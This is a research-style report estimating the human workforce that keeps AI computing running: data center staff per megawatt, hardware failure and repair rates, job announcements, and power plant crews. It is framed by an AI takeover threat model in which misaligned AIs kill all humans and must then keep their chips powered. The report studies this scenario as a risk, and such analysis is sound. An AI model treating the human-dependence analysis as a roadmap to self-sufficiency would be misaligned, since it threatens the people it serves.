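# How many people it takes to keep AI computing running: bottom-up estimates of the workforce

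## The question and how such a count is made

AI systems run on specialized chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in large buildings called data centers. The chips need electricity, cooling and occasional replacement. Technicians work inside the data centers, while people elsewhere run power plants, repair transmission lines, supply fuel and make new chips. Nobody has published a full count of these workers. Anyone who wants a total has to build it from the bottom up by finding a staffing figure for each activity, scaling it to the amount of AI in question, and adding up the results.

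The people interested in this total are mostly those who worry about AI taking over. If AI systems with goals opposed to ours killed every human while humans still ran the power plants, the AIs would soon lose electricity. So the size of the workforce affects which catastrophes are possible, and when.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee tried to estimate how many people it takes to keep AI running. Cotra works at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, and Lee writes about AI at Understanding AI. Cotra estimated that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, but she called this a guess. She asked for someone to map the whole production stack, including how many people, machines and power plants keep the AIs going, and how many humans could die tomorrow without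 the AIs being any worse off. She said that whether the answer is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000 matters a lot for judging the danger.

Lee agreed with her about the present but disagreed about how far the number can fall. Cotra asked him to imagine a thousand unskilled people with cameras on their heads and earpieces in their ears, doing whatever physical work an AI told them to do. Lee thought such a society was possible in principle, but put its workforce in the tens of millions. When pressed on a version with millions of robots and only thousands of humans, he still said no, and added that he didn't know whether the true figure was in the millions or the hundreds of millions. Neither of them showed a calculation or claimed to have done one. The figures they discussed range from a thousand to hundreds of millions, so a calculation could help narrow them.

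### Keeping the chips on, keeping the stock constant, and growing

Cotra had described the end point of this decline, where AI needs no human workers, in a January 2026 post in her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*. She defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power supply and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

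Ability alone doesn't meet the definition. An AI might be capable of running a power plant through robots, but if people are still running the plants when everyone dies, the AI has to get robots built and into position before the grid fails. Cotra counts this dependence on deployment as an advantage of her definition. She expects AI companies and chip factories to race to automate their own work as soon as AIs can handle all of it, and she thinks anyone who strongly doubts this has a real and important disagreement with her about the future of AI. Because the definition depends on deployment, counting the jobs people still fill is also a way to track progress toward the milestone.

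Her post separates the work of keeping AI computing running from the work of expanding it. Keeping it running involves both repairing and replacing equipment, but these happen on very different timescales, so it helps to consider three aims separately: maintaining and repairing the equipment, replacing it, and adding more.

Keeping existing chips running requires only the people who run the data centers, power plants, grid and fuel supply. They can do this for a good while, but chips fail, and without new ones the stock shrinks. Keeping the stock constant also requires everyone who makes and installs replacements, including workers at chip factories and transformer works, builders, and the suppliers of all of them. Growing the stock requires making more than wears out, and in Cotra's account the supply chain for this extends back to mining high-purity quartz for silicon.

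Her definition demands growth, the hardest of the three aims. But she points out that AIs could at first multiply on the hardware they already have, by distilling themselves into smaller models (training a small model to imitate a large one) or by making their code more efficient. That growth would need no extra miners or builders, so the case of a constant stock of chips is more relevant to her definition than it looks. In the *Asterisk* conversation, Cotra expected weaker milestones than full self-sufficiency to be more useful for policy.

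### How much AI there is to look after

Staffing figures have to be tied to some measure of size, and electric power is a better one than computing speed because the transformers, pumps, chillers and turbines that people look after are sized according to power. Computing speed keeps rising as chips improve. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), from a research group that tracks the growth of AI, puts the gain in energy efficiency among leading chips at roughly 40% a year. The same hall with the same cooling plant does far more computation than it did a few years ago, and it doesn't obviously need more technicians. The two measures differ widely in China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written to support a scenario about Europe's place in AI, estimates that China has about 11.5% of the world's AI compute by power but only around 5% by computing capacity. China therefore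 needs more than twice as much electrical plant per unit of computation as the world average, and presumably more people to run it.

In this report, a compute base is a stock of AI chips and the buildings and power needed to run them. Its size is measured in megawatts (MW, a million watts) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). A current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven.

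Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its catalog of AI data centers converts chip power to the power of the whole site in two steps. First, it counts the processors, memory and networking around the chip, which raise each watt of chip power to about 1.74 watts of IT power, the draw of the computing equipment alone. It then adds cooling and electrical losses to get facility power, the draw of the whole site, by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others. A 1,000-watt chip therefore accounts for 2,100 to 2,400 watts at the site's connection to the grid, and a megawatt of facility power supports about 410 to 480 such chips. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, likewise finds that less than half of an AI data center's power reaches the chips.

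It is easy to get a staffing figure wrong by confusing IT power with facility power. Suppose a site has 100 workers, 100 MW of IT power and 140 MW of facility power. It employs one worker per megawatt of IT power, or 0.71 per megawatt of facility power. Multiplying the higher figure by the world's facility power would overstate the workforce by 40%.

Compute bases vary widely in size. The largest AI data center by IT power that Epoch AI knows of is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW. The second largest is Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves the AI company Anthropic, at 1,037 MW. A whole company's fleet can be of similar size. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI's fleet grew from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, enough to power roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

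Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major makers had sold worldwide through 2025 need about 30 GW of facility power. New York State's peak demand is about 31 GW, and that of the Netherlands is 19 GW. Epoch multiplies the number of chips of each type by the maximum power in the chip's specification, adds up the results and multiplies the total by 2.5 to account for everything else in the building.

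Working backwards, 30 GW implies 12 GW for the chips alone and, at 1.74 watts of IT power per watt of chip power, about 21 GW of IT power. The 12 GW is consistent with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which estimates that the chips draw over 10 GW before any overhead. Divided among the roughly 20 million chips that Epoch counts, 12 GW is 600 watts per chip. This is less than a current flagship chip draws, presumably because the stock includes many smaller and older chips.

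Thirty gigawatts is probably a high estimate of what was running at the end of 2025. The multiplier of 2.5 comes from one recent Nvidia server design, and Epoch's own factors for buildings would give 25 to 29 GW. The estimate also assumes that every chip runs at full power at the same moment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* includes chips that owners have since retired and chips that have been delivered but not yet plugged in. Epoch leaves out the smaller chipmakers, which lowers the estimate, but it thinks the effect is very small.

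Capacity also differs from use. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware* reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that all data centers, AI or otherwise, would have a peak demand of 104 GW in 2025 and use 447 terawatt-hours of electricity over the year. Spread evenly over 8,760 hours, that is a steady draw of 51 GW, about half the peak. AI sites may well average a higher share of their peak. The gap matters for a headcount because the number of workers who maintain the chillers depends on how much equipment is installed, while the number who deliver the gas depends on how much the site burns.

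The stock has grown a lot in the year since the end of 2025, but a newer total is hard to find. Epoch AI was still giving the late-2025 figure in November 2026, and Ostrovsky wrote in July only of "tens of gigawatts". Growth rates allow a rough update. Europe 2031 starts from the same 30 GW and puts current growth at about 2.2 times a year, slowing later, with 370 GW by 2031. Uptime Intelligence forecast a doubling in *Gen AI power consumption set to double in 2026* (2025). Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity over a year, and dividing by 1.4 to account for a 40% gain in efficiency leaves power growing about 1.9 times. These rates imply a world total of 56 to 66 GW by the end of 2026. The 30 GW figure is still the better one to build on because it is based on chip sales rather than extrapolation, but doubling it gives a rough figure for the present.

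With a figure for the compute base, we can test the guesses from *Asterisk* against staffing data. The table divides each possible workforce by 30 GW, using 20 million, the lowest reading, for "tens of millions".

| People needed worldwide | Per MW of facility power | Per GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 667 | 667,000 |
| 1 million | 33 | 33,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.3 | 3,300 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 330 |
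| 1,000 | 0.033 | 33 |

Cotra's guess means at least 667 people per megawatt, or more than one per chip. That isn't absurd on its face, since a chip has a very long supply chain behind it, but it's a lot of people for a device that draws about as much power as a microwave oven.

### The formula

The count itself is one line:

$$W = \sum_i a_i Q_i + \sum_j \frac{B_j}{T_j}$$

*W* is the workforce in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's normal working year, so two half-time jobs count as one. The first sum covers continuing work. For each activity *i*, *Q* is the quantity (megawatts of data center, tons of fuel a year) and *a* is the staffing coefficient, the number of workers per unit. The second sum covers one-off work, such as putting up a building. *B* is the labor required in person-years, and *T* is the number of years the building or other product lasts.

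A hypothetical 100 MW data center with one worker for every two megawatts has a staff of 50. If 1,500 builders spent two years on it, they put in 3,000 person-years of work, which averages out to 100 workers when spread over the building's thirty-year life. The builders therefore count for twice as much as the staff, although none of them work there in most years.

Dividing by the lifetime gives the workforce needed to keep the stock constant. Growth needs an extra term. If chips last five years, keeping the stock constant means replacing a fifth of it each year. If the stock is also to double within the year, the factories have to make that fifth plus a whole second stock, which is six times as many chips. How long AI chips last is disputed, as Epoch AI notes, but the growth term is large for any plausible lifetime. Chip sales have risen so fast that the last two years of shipments would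 make up a large majority of the world's stock even if no chip ever wore out. So the people who make AI chips today work mostly on growth, and counting all of them as the workforce that "sustains" AI would overstate how many people it takes to maintain the current stock.

A constant stock may still need more than a sixth of them, because many activities have a minimum scale, the smallest workforce they can run with, however little they produce. A chip factory running at a sixth of its capacity would still need someone who understands each kind of machine. Lee's example is a mine in Chile, which needs somebody on site. The formula therefore uses the minimum workforce *m* for any term where *aQ* is smaller than *m*. These minimums may hardly affect the count for a compute base the size of the world's, but they could make up nearly all of it for a single small cluster, and then the number of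 people per megawatt means very little.

The commonest floor is the round-the-clock post, a job that someone must be doing at every hour, such as watching the control room of a power plant. A week has 168 hours and a standard working week has 40, so one post takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people. They also go on holiday, fall ill and attend training. If each of them is away for eight weeks of the year, each works 44 weeks of 40 hours, or 1,760 hours, and covering the year's 8,760 hours takes 4.98 people. Call it five. (Two people on twelve-hour shifts every day of the year could also hold the post, for as long as they lasted.)

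Each post needs five employees at both a 10 MW site and a 1,000 MW site, so one post adds 0.5 workers per megawatt at the small site and 0.005 at the large one. The five-to-one ratio also makes the 33 people per gigawatt in the bottom row of the table look very low. If all of them worked shifts, only six or seven would be on duty at any moment, and they would have to cover the data center, its power plants, and its share of every mine and factory that supplies them.

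### Where job figures mislead

The formula's accuracy depends on its coefficients, and most published job figures were produced for other purposes. A developer who wants a permit or a tax break has an incentive to quote the largest number available, which is usually the construction crew at its peak. Counting the 1,500 builders in the example above as permanent would give the site a workforce of 1,550, when the right figure is 150. Some companies fill fewer permanent jobs than they announce and some fill more, so a headcount from a working site is better evidence than press releases.

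Workers can be counted twice wherever two industries overlap. Ostrovsky describes AI companies turning to on-site gas generation because grid connections are slow. The crew of such a plant might be counted once as data center staff and again in power generation statistics. Contractors raise the same problem, since a security guard can appear in both the site's headcount and the guard company's.

A workforce estimate can describe an average or a minimum, and the two can differ even when both are accurate. Dividing a utility's employees by its megawatts gives an average that includes the people who send out household bills and answer complaints about them. An AI that needed only to keep its chips on could do without those employees. Averages reflect how companies operate now, with customers, regulators and competitors to consider, so they usually overstate what the physical work requires. But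 an average from large plants can understate the requirement for a small compute base, which has fewer megawatts over which to spread the fixed posts. Epoch's catalog covers about 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, and Epoch warns that data centers under 100 MW could make up a good deal of the rest. A staffing ratio from a gigawatt campus may not fit these smaller sites.

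### Operating, replacement and supporting workforces

A total also depends on where the counting stops. In the *Asterisk* conversation, the interviewer, Clara Collier, told Cotra that she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy behind AI from the rest of the economy. Miners supply the ore, truck drivers move it, and farmers feed the drivers. A count that follows this chain far enough includes most of the world's workers, which may be how someone arrives at tens of millions without calculating. Cotra didn't say where in the chain her guess stops.

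Sorting the workers into three layers shows where a count stops. The operating workforce runs and repairs the data centers, power plants, grid and fuel supply. If these people all stopped work, problems would start quickly. The replacement workforce makes and installs equipment to replace what wears out, with the labor averaged over the equipment's lifetime. Without these workers, the stock of working chips would shrink over years. The supporting workforce includes the suppliers of those suppliers, along with everyone who feeds, houses, treats and trains all these workers.

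The operating workforce might be able to keep the chips running for a few months with little more than the food already in warehouses. Keeping the number of chips constant for decades also requires people to make replacements, supply the manufacturers and produce food. If the number of chips grows, the replacement workforce and its suppliers must grow the most.

A careless count of the supporting workforce can grow far too large, because nearly everyone supplies somebody who supplies somebody else. Counting only the relevant share of each person's work limits this. If a farmer's harvest feeds a hundred households and one of them is a power-line worker's, the farmer adds a hundredth of a person to the total. This method slightly undercounts the people needed, because some work has a minimum scale. A town of line workers needs a whole surgeon, even if the surgeon has no patients for most of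 the week.

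## How many people run an AI data center

The staff inside a data center are the easiest part of the operating workforce to count, because they all work at one address and companies often announce planned headcounts. Even so, published figures for a single campus in Abilene, Texas, range from 57 to nearly 1,700. To judge which figures are believable, it helps to know what these people do and how much of their work grows with the number of machines.

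### The jobs on site

*How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job* (Rumage, 2026) describes the main jobs. Critical facilities engineers look after the switchgear, backup batteries, generators and chillers that provide power and cooling. Data center technicians install servers and network switches, run the cables and replace what fails. Operations managers supervise the staff and deal with contractors. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, by Pitcock (2026), a senior vice president at Oracle, adds guards and the people who receive shipments and order parts. Oracle runs several of the largest sites that OpenAI uses. The workforce also includes cleaners and the controls technicians who maintain the sensors and software that monitor the building.

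Many of these jobs are round-the-clock posts. Ascierto, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *The people challenge*, a staffing forecast for the data center advisory firm Uptime Institute, list seven: guards, operations managers, facility engineers, cooling technicians, mechanics, controls technicians and specialists in infrastructure-management software. At five employees per post, one of each takes 35 people. Small sites come close to this. Rumage puts the staff of an average site of 2 to 5 MW at about 30, which is 6 to 15 people per megawatt. (In a small building one person often does two or three of these jobs.)

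A large campus needs more people than this, since one engineer can't watch ten buildings. But the number of posts grows with the number of buildings, and each building now holds far more equipment than before. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, reports that a typical data center has grown from a few megawatts to more than 100. Cleaners, storekeepers and planners can mostly work ordinary day shifts, so they don't need the five-to-one ratio.

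Operators want a server technician on site at night for urgent faults. Otherwise, the number of technicians, by contrast with other staff, depends on how many machines there are and how often they break.

### How often the machines break

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs a faulty machine. Monitoring software takes the machine offline and runs stress tests on it for many hours. A diagnostic program then uses the results to work out which of the machine's over 100 replaceable parts is probably at fault and what to do about it. A technician carries out the recommended repair, which is often to unplug the part and plug it back in, and the tests start again. If too many rounds fail, expert technicians take over the diagnosis.

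Google compared a new diagnostic program with its older hand-written rules. On servers with Nvidia's H100 chips, the new program raised the share of cases that software could diagnose from 83% to 94% and cut the time machines spent under repair by 18%. Software therefore already diagnoses most faults, and most technicians mainly have to find the right rack and swap the right part.

The best data on failure rates come from companies training large models, because a single broken server can stop the whole job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs (the most common kind of AI chip) had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Hardware caused 78% of them, and the largest single source was the memory attached to the chips. The paper puts the rate on 100,000 GPUs at one failure every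 18 minutes, or 80 a day. With eight GPUs to a server, that is 6.4 per 1,000 servers per day, nearly three times the rate of the smaller job. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 63 servers with newer Nvidia chips, or 4.9 per 1,000 servers per day.

Many of these failures never reach a technician. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from training failures, cites figures showing that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. For every fault code that Lablup's cluster logged, Nvidia recommended restarting the program, resetting the chip or rebooting the server, and software can do all three.

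*DumpsterCluster* (2026) counts part replacements in a cluster of 128 second-hand GPUs, several generations old. In a year of continuous running, the cluster had 58 incidents, and only eight needed a new part. Modern clusters may be worse. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If that is a percentage of servers, it comes to 0.7 to 1.6 failures per 1,000 servers per day, below the 1.8 hardware interruptions in Meta's smaller job.

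These rates allow a rough estimate of the number of technicians. A gigawatt of facility power supports about 55,000 servers with eight 1,000-watt chips each. At 1.8 hardware faults per 1,000 servers per day, they have 99 faults a day. The hands-on time per fault has to be assumed. At two hours, including the walk, fetching the part and any second attempt, repairs take 198 hours a day. An employee who works 1,760 hours a year averages 4.8 hours per calendar day, so the gigawatt needs about 41 repair technicians.

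The number rises to about 290 people under less favorable assumptions, with 6.4 faults per 1,000 servers and a technician spending four hours on each. If only 14% of Meta's 2.3 interruptions needed a new part, as in the second-hand cluster, and software fixed the rest, seven people would be enough. Even the highest of these estimates is only 0.29 technicians per megawatt.

The calculation misses some work. Training logs record only faults that disturb the job, so a failed spare part may not appear in them. They also contain little information about how long difficult cases take. At Meta, engineers traced 37 interruptions to seven servers with chips that silently produced wrong numbers, and some of the investigations took days. Network faults add only about eight repairs a day for the gigawatt, based on eight links per server and Alibaba's experience, cited in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*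 (2026), that 0.057% of the links between servers and their switches fail each month. Newer chips may also raise failure rates, since *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the previous generation.

The number of power and cooling engineers a site needs depends on how much power and cooling equipment it has and how long the owner is willing to wait for help when something goes wrong. JLARC notes that a data center has hundreds of electrical and mechanical components that wear out and need replacing. Failure rates are a poor guide to how many engineers are needed. Cooling caused two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's log, but that number is low partly because people maintain the cooling.

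A hypothetical 1,000 MW campus with ten buildings shows how these jobs might add up. Keeping two engineers and a guard in each building around the clock takes 150 employees. Staffing a two-person control room and two guarded gates takes another 20. With 41 repair technicians and, say, 100 people on day shifts for planned maintenance, stores, cleaning and management, the total is 311, or 0.31 per megawatt. The energy news site Latitude Media gives an industry benchmark of 25 to 40 operators per 100 MW at the most automated campuses, or 0.25 to 0.40 per megawatt. The estimate falls within that range, but the benchmark is imprecise, since the same article later gives 25 to 40 operators for a 250 MW site.

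### What companies announce

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is the largest site with a published staffing figure. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives about 1,000 operating jobs for 5 GW of IT capacity, or 0.2 per megawatt. According to Rumage, Google's 500 MW campus in Kansas City will have 200 permanent jobs, or 0.4 per megawatt.

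Abilene is the first campus of Stargate, the program to build data centers for OpenAI. Bloomberg found city documents in which the developers guaranteed at least 57 full-time jobs in return for tax breaks. The city's development corporation expected 100 jobs from the first phase, which was to draw 200 MW of a planned 1.2 GW. That is 0.5 workers per megawatt. Dividing those 100 jobs by the full 1.2 GW would give 0.08, which is too low by a factor of six. A year later, Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* (2026) reported about 300 permanent jobs for the finished site.

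Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, promised nearly 1,700 jobs across the campus and a nearby 600 MW expansion in a 2025 fact sheet. Oracle and OpenAI have since decided against the expansion lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*, so some of those jobs may be at another company or may never exist. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the campus at 824 MW of IT power as of November 2026.

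Oracle also promises more than 1,600 jobs in Shackelford County, 20 kilometers away. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 1,400 MW of IT power there, but none of it was running in July 2026.

| Site | Permanent jobs | Power | Jobs per MW | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion | about 1,000 | 5,000 MW (IT) | 0.20 | Louisiana Economic Development |
| Google, Kansas City | 200 | 500 MW | 0.40 | Rumage |
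| Abilene, guaranteed minimum | 57 | 1,200 MW | 0.05 | Bloomberg |
| Abilene, 2026 press report | about 300 | 1,200 MW | 0.25 | Construction Owners |
| Abilene with expansion | nearly 1,700 | 1,800 MW | 0.94 | Oracle |
| Shackelford | over 1,600 | 1,400 MW (IT) | 1.14 | Oracle, Epoch AI |

### Why the figures differ

Estimates differ partly because some count only a company's own employees and others include contractors. Data center companies told JLARC that about half the full-time workers in a typical building are contractors, including electricians, pipefitters and guards. A figure that covers only the company's own employees could therefore be half the true one. Bloomberg reports that Microsoft employed 325 people across all its Texas data centers and expected to have 791 employees and contractors there by the end of 2026. Part of that increase is growth, but part may come from including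 contractors. Neither number includes a chipmaker's repair crew that visits when needed. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that, in a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips, the schedules of outside repairers were the main limit on how fast a broken server returned to service.

Developers and tenants also count different people. At a Stargate campus in New Mexico, the developers forecast up to 750 permanent jobs, and Oracle, the tenant, later said up to 1,500. Albuquerque Journal's *Oracle doubles Project Jupiter job projections* quotes Oracle as saying the site needs a much larger team for its electrical, mechanical, server and network equipment. The developers may have left out much of the server staff, who work for the tenant. A tenant's count can likewise leave out the developer's staff. DatacenterDynamics found Oracle advertising for at least 35 technicians at Abilene, plus several for nights, while the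 developer, Crusoe, was giving a figure of more than 100 jobs, including turbine operators.

The promised job counts may also differ in whether they include power plant workers such as those turbine operators. The New Mexico and Shackelford campuses will generate their own electricity from gas, and their promised jobs may well include the people who run the engines. Hyperion's 1,000 jobs don't include power plant workers, because the utility Entergy is building the gas plants and employs their crews. Latitude Media describes a more extreme case in Maine, where a developer promised 100 permanent jobs at a site that came with 150 MW of solar panels and a hydroelectric plant. Power plant crews should be counted with the people who supply electricity rather than with the data center's staff.

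Incentives also affect the job figures. Companies have reason to keep a legal guarantee low, since they may lose their tax break if they miss it, and this is probably why Abilene's is only 57 jobs. Public promises tend to be too high, because jobs help win political support. In New Mexico, the Albuquerque Journal reports, the prospect of careers and training was essential to winning the support of local politicians. Tax rules may also change how many people a site employs. Virginia's sales tax exemption normally requires at least 50 jobs, and companies told JLARC that a typical building has 50 workers. This could be a coincidence, but a company that could manage with 40 would have a good reason to hire ten more to qualify for the exemption.

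Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* estimates job gains without relying on companies' promises, by comparing places where companies built large data centers with places where they announced one and then canceled it. The typical county gained roughly 100 to 200 jobs. That is closer to the lower announcements than to Oracle's, but most of the sites in the data, which run from 2003 to 2024, are much smaller than Abilene.

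### Virginia, and a misleading category

Virginia is the best test of the site figures because it has so many data centers in operation. JLARC estimated that they had over 8,000 full-time workers in the 2023 fiscal year, contractors included. Set against the roughly 5,050 MW that the state's data centers use, that is 1.6 per megawatt, eight times the ratio at Hyperion. (The power figure is slightly newer than the jobs figure, so the true ratio was probably a bit higher.)

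Most of the gap disappears when we compare staffing by floor area. Virginia's 63 million square feet of data centers have about 32 workers per 250,000 square feet, and Hyperion will have about 25. Virginia's data centers draw about 80 watts per square foot, while Hyperion will draw 500. Meta is therefore planning to put about six times as much power into each square foot while hiring a similar number of people for the same floor area. We should expect this if round-the-clock posts make up much of the staff.

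The same comparison casts doubt on Oracle's promises. At Shackelford, 1,600 people in 3.7 million square feet comes to 108 per 250,000 square feet, more than double the 50 that companies described to JLARC. Even 50 seems high, because applying it to all of Virginia gives 12,600 workers, well above JLARC's own estimate. AI equipment may need more staff per square foot, and the gas engines will need a crew, but together they would have to add a lot of workers to explain the difference.

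Much larger figures circulate because of a problem with official statistics. Estimates of US data center employment usually come from industry category 518210, which covers data processing, hosting and related services. JLARC warns that most jobs in the category are unrelated to data centers, which accounted for only 15% of them in Virginia in 2016. Most of the others were in IT services such as document scanning and software development, much of it for the federal government. The category also misses most data center jobs. Of those that researchers could identify, only 41% were in it, and another 30% were under wired telecommunications carriers.

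Food & Water Watch's *Artificial Jobs* (2026) shows how large an error this can cause. An industry group commissioned a report from the accounting firm PwC, which counted the whole category and found 603,000 people working directly in American data centers in 2023. The report ranked Virginia ninth among the states, although Virginia has about a third of the country's capacity. Divided by Food & Water Watch's capacity figures, PwC's count comes to about 39 workers per megawatt. Food & Water Watch's own estimate is 7,600 workers in Virginia in 2024 and as few as 23,000 in the whole country. The group campaigns for a halt to data center construction and so has a reason to prefer a low number, but its Virginia figure is close to JLARC's. Food & Water Watch also found that Virginia added 1.12 jobs in the entire category for each megawatt that the main utility connected in 2023 and 2024.

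### Two million workers in the world's data centers

The Uptime Institute has made the most detailed count of data center workers. Ascierto and colleagues began with a list of more than 230 job roles, from choosing a site to cleaning the server halls. They estimated the hours each role requires in data centers of different types and sizes, using Uptime's records and interviews with companies that own about 350 data centers in total. They then multiplied those hours by the number of data centers of each kind worldwide. They estimated 2.0 million FTEs in 2019 and forecast nearly 2.3 million for 2025. The total includes design and construction, but most of it is operations.

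The published forecast has no matching capacity figure for 2019, so the ratio uses 2025. Gartner's forecast of 104 GW for all data centers that year gives 22 workers per megawatt. A second estimate draws on JLARC's study. Northern Virginia has about 80% of the state's data center industry and 13% of the capacity that data centers report worldwide, which implies roughly 31 GW worldwide in 2024 and about 74 workers per megawatt. That ratio is almost certainly too high, because reported capacity leaves out many of the private facilities that Uptime counts. Even the lower estimate of 22 is more than a hundred times Hyperion's ratio.

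The main reason is that most of the world's data centers are small. Banks, hospitals and retailers run their own, and each one needs a technician and an electrician no matter how little computing it does. Ascierto and colleagues assume that most sites above 5,000 square feet need staff on site or on call at all hours. At Virginia's average power density, a 5,000-square-foot building draws 0.4 MW. Filling two posts around the clock would take ten people, or 25 per megawatt, which is already above the world average.

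Other choices raise the total further. The model includes corporate planners and the builders of new sites, whose labor belongs to the replacement workforce. It also describes well-run, fully staffed data centers, though Uptime acknowledges in the forecast that many real jobs stay unfilled. The 2.3 million estimate is no use for AI campuses, which are far larger, but these choices don't make it a bad estimate of what Uptime set out to measure.

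### Workers per megawatt

A reasonable low coefficient is 0.15 workers per megawatt of facility power, which is Hyperion's ratio after converting from IT power and assuming that Meta's 1,000 jobs include contractors. The central coefficient is 0.5, somewhat above the figures for the hypothetical campus, Google and the industry benchmark, to allow for contractors that announcements leave out. The high coefficient is 1.5, which is above what Oracle has promised and close to the average for Virginia, where many buildings are older and less power-dense.

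All three coefficients exclude the crews of on-site power plants, and they apply only to large sites. A small site still needs about 30 people if it keeps normal round-the-clock staffing, so the central coefficient gives too few people for sites below 60 MW. A worldwide workforce of 100,000 would allow 3.3 workers per megawatt. Even the high coefficient is less than half of that, which leaves most of that workforce for power, fuel and hardware. The coefficients also exclude the people who maintain network links between sites. Brookings found that telecommunications employment rises around the big cloud companies' campuses, which suggests that these links need some extra workers.

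## How many people supply its electricity

An AI data center draws electricity every hour of the year, and most of the people who supply it work elsewhere. They operate power plants, drill for gas, mine coal and uranium, and repair power lines. Governments publish good figures on these jobs, but the figures cover the electricity used by all customers, so it is hard to decide how many of the workers a data center depends on.

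There are two reasonable ways to count the people who supply a data center's electricity. We can imagine that the data center has its own power plants and count only the people those plants need, which gives about 1,000 people for a steady 1 GW. Or we can assign data centers the same share of the world's energy workers as they use of its electricity, which gives about 9,000 people for the same 1 GW.

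### Power plant crews

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, private companies that generate electricity in the US employed 161,100 people in December 2025. MyChesCo's *U.S. Energy Jobs Fell 1% in 2025 as Grid Hiring Grew* reports that the Department of Energy's annual survey found 919,000 jobs in electricity generation. That is nearly six times as many, because the survey includes people who build plants. In solar power, the Bureau notes, the department's survey for 2024 put 49% of the jobs in construction and only 4% in utilities. The Bureau's narrower count is therefore the better one for the operating workforce. Forecasts also mix construction with operation. RACE for 2030's *The Australian Electricity Workforce for the 2024 Integrated System Plan* (2024) finds that Australia's electricity workforce must double to 66,300 by 2029 to carry out a rapid building plan.

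It leaves out government-owned plants, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors and the big federal dams, and it counts a contract welder under the welding firm. It also reports 192 jobs per nuclear establishment, but the workforce per reactor is about 400. Dividing the industry's 37,202 workers by 192 gives 194 establishments, about twice the number of American reactors, so many of the establishments must be offices or other sites.

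A staffing coefficient is the number of workers divided by capacity, but a data center needs steady output, and no plant runs at full power all year. A plant's capacity factor is its actual output over a year divided by what it would have produced at full power. American solar farms have a capacity factor of 23.2%, so a steady gigawatt takes 4.3 GW of panels and 4.3 times the crew needed for 1 GW of panels.

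| Source | Workers | Capacity (GW) | Workers per MW of capacity | Capacity factor | Workers per GW of steady output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas and coal | 74,900 | 681 | 0.11 | 41% | 270 |
| Nuclear | 37,202 | 98 | 0.38 | 90% | 420 |
| Hydropower | 8,030 | 80 | 0.10 | 35% | 290 |
| Wind | 15,049 | 159 | 0.09 | 34% | 280 |
| Solar, without batteries | 16,928 | 148 | 0.11 | 23% | 490 |

The worker counts in the table come from the Bureau, and the capacities are based on data from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Energy Central (2025), a site for the power industry, gives the EIA's forecasts of gas, coal and nuclear capacity for October 2026. The wind and solar capacities come from *Highlights of EIA's Latest "Short-Term Energy Outlook"* (2025) by SUN DAY Campaign, a group that promotes renewable energy. SUN DAY Campaign (2026) lists the capacity factors for wind, solar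 and hydropower. The hydropower capacity is back-calculated from the dams' output in 2025.

EIA forecasts imply that the United States generated about 4,260 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, with gas, coal and nuclear supplying 75%. Subtracting about 780 terawatt-hours for nuclear leaves 2,420 from gas and coal, an average of 276 GW. This estimate doesn't use Energy Central's capacity factors for the first eleven months of 2025, which are 58.4% for gas and 48.4% for coal. Applied to all 681 GW of gas and coal capacity, they would imply far more electricity than those plants generate, presumably because the gas figure covers only the more efficient plants.

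Gas and coal share a row because official statistics combine them, as the Department of Energy (2025) notes. A coal plant surely needs more people than a gas plant, since it has conveyors, pulverizers and ash to handle. If it needs twice as many per unit of output, the Bureau's total implies about 210 workers per gigawatt for gas and 420 for coal.

The hydropower figure is too low. The federal government alone owns about half of American hydropower capacity, and the Bureau counts none of its dam workers, so the true coefficient is probably at least double. The wind figure may be too high. American wind farms had 0.06 workers per megawatt at the end of 2021. Since then the number of workers has nearly doubled, while capacity has grown by only a fifth. Running the turbines doesn't take that many more people, so some of the new workers are probably developing new wind farms. Solar stayed at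 0.11 workers per megawatt over the same period, even though capacity more than doubled.

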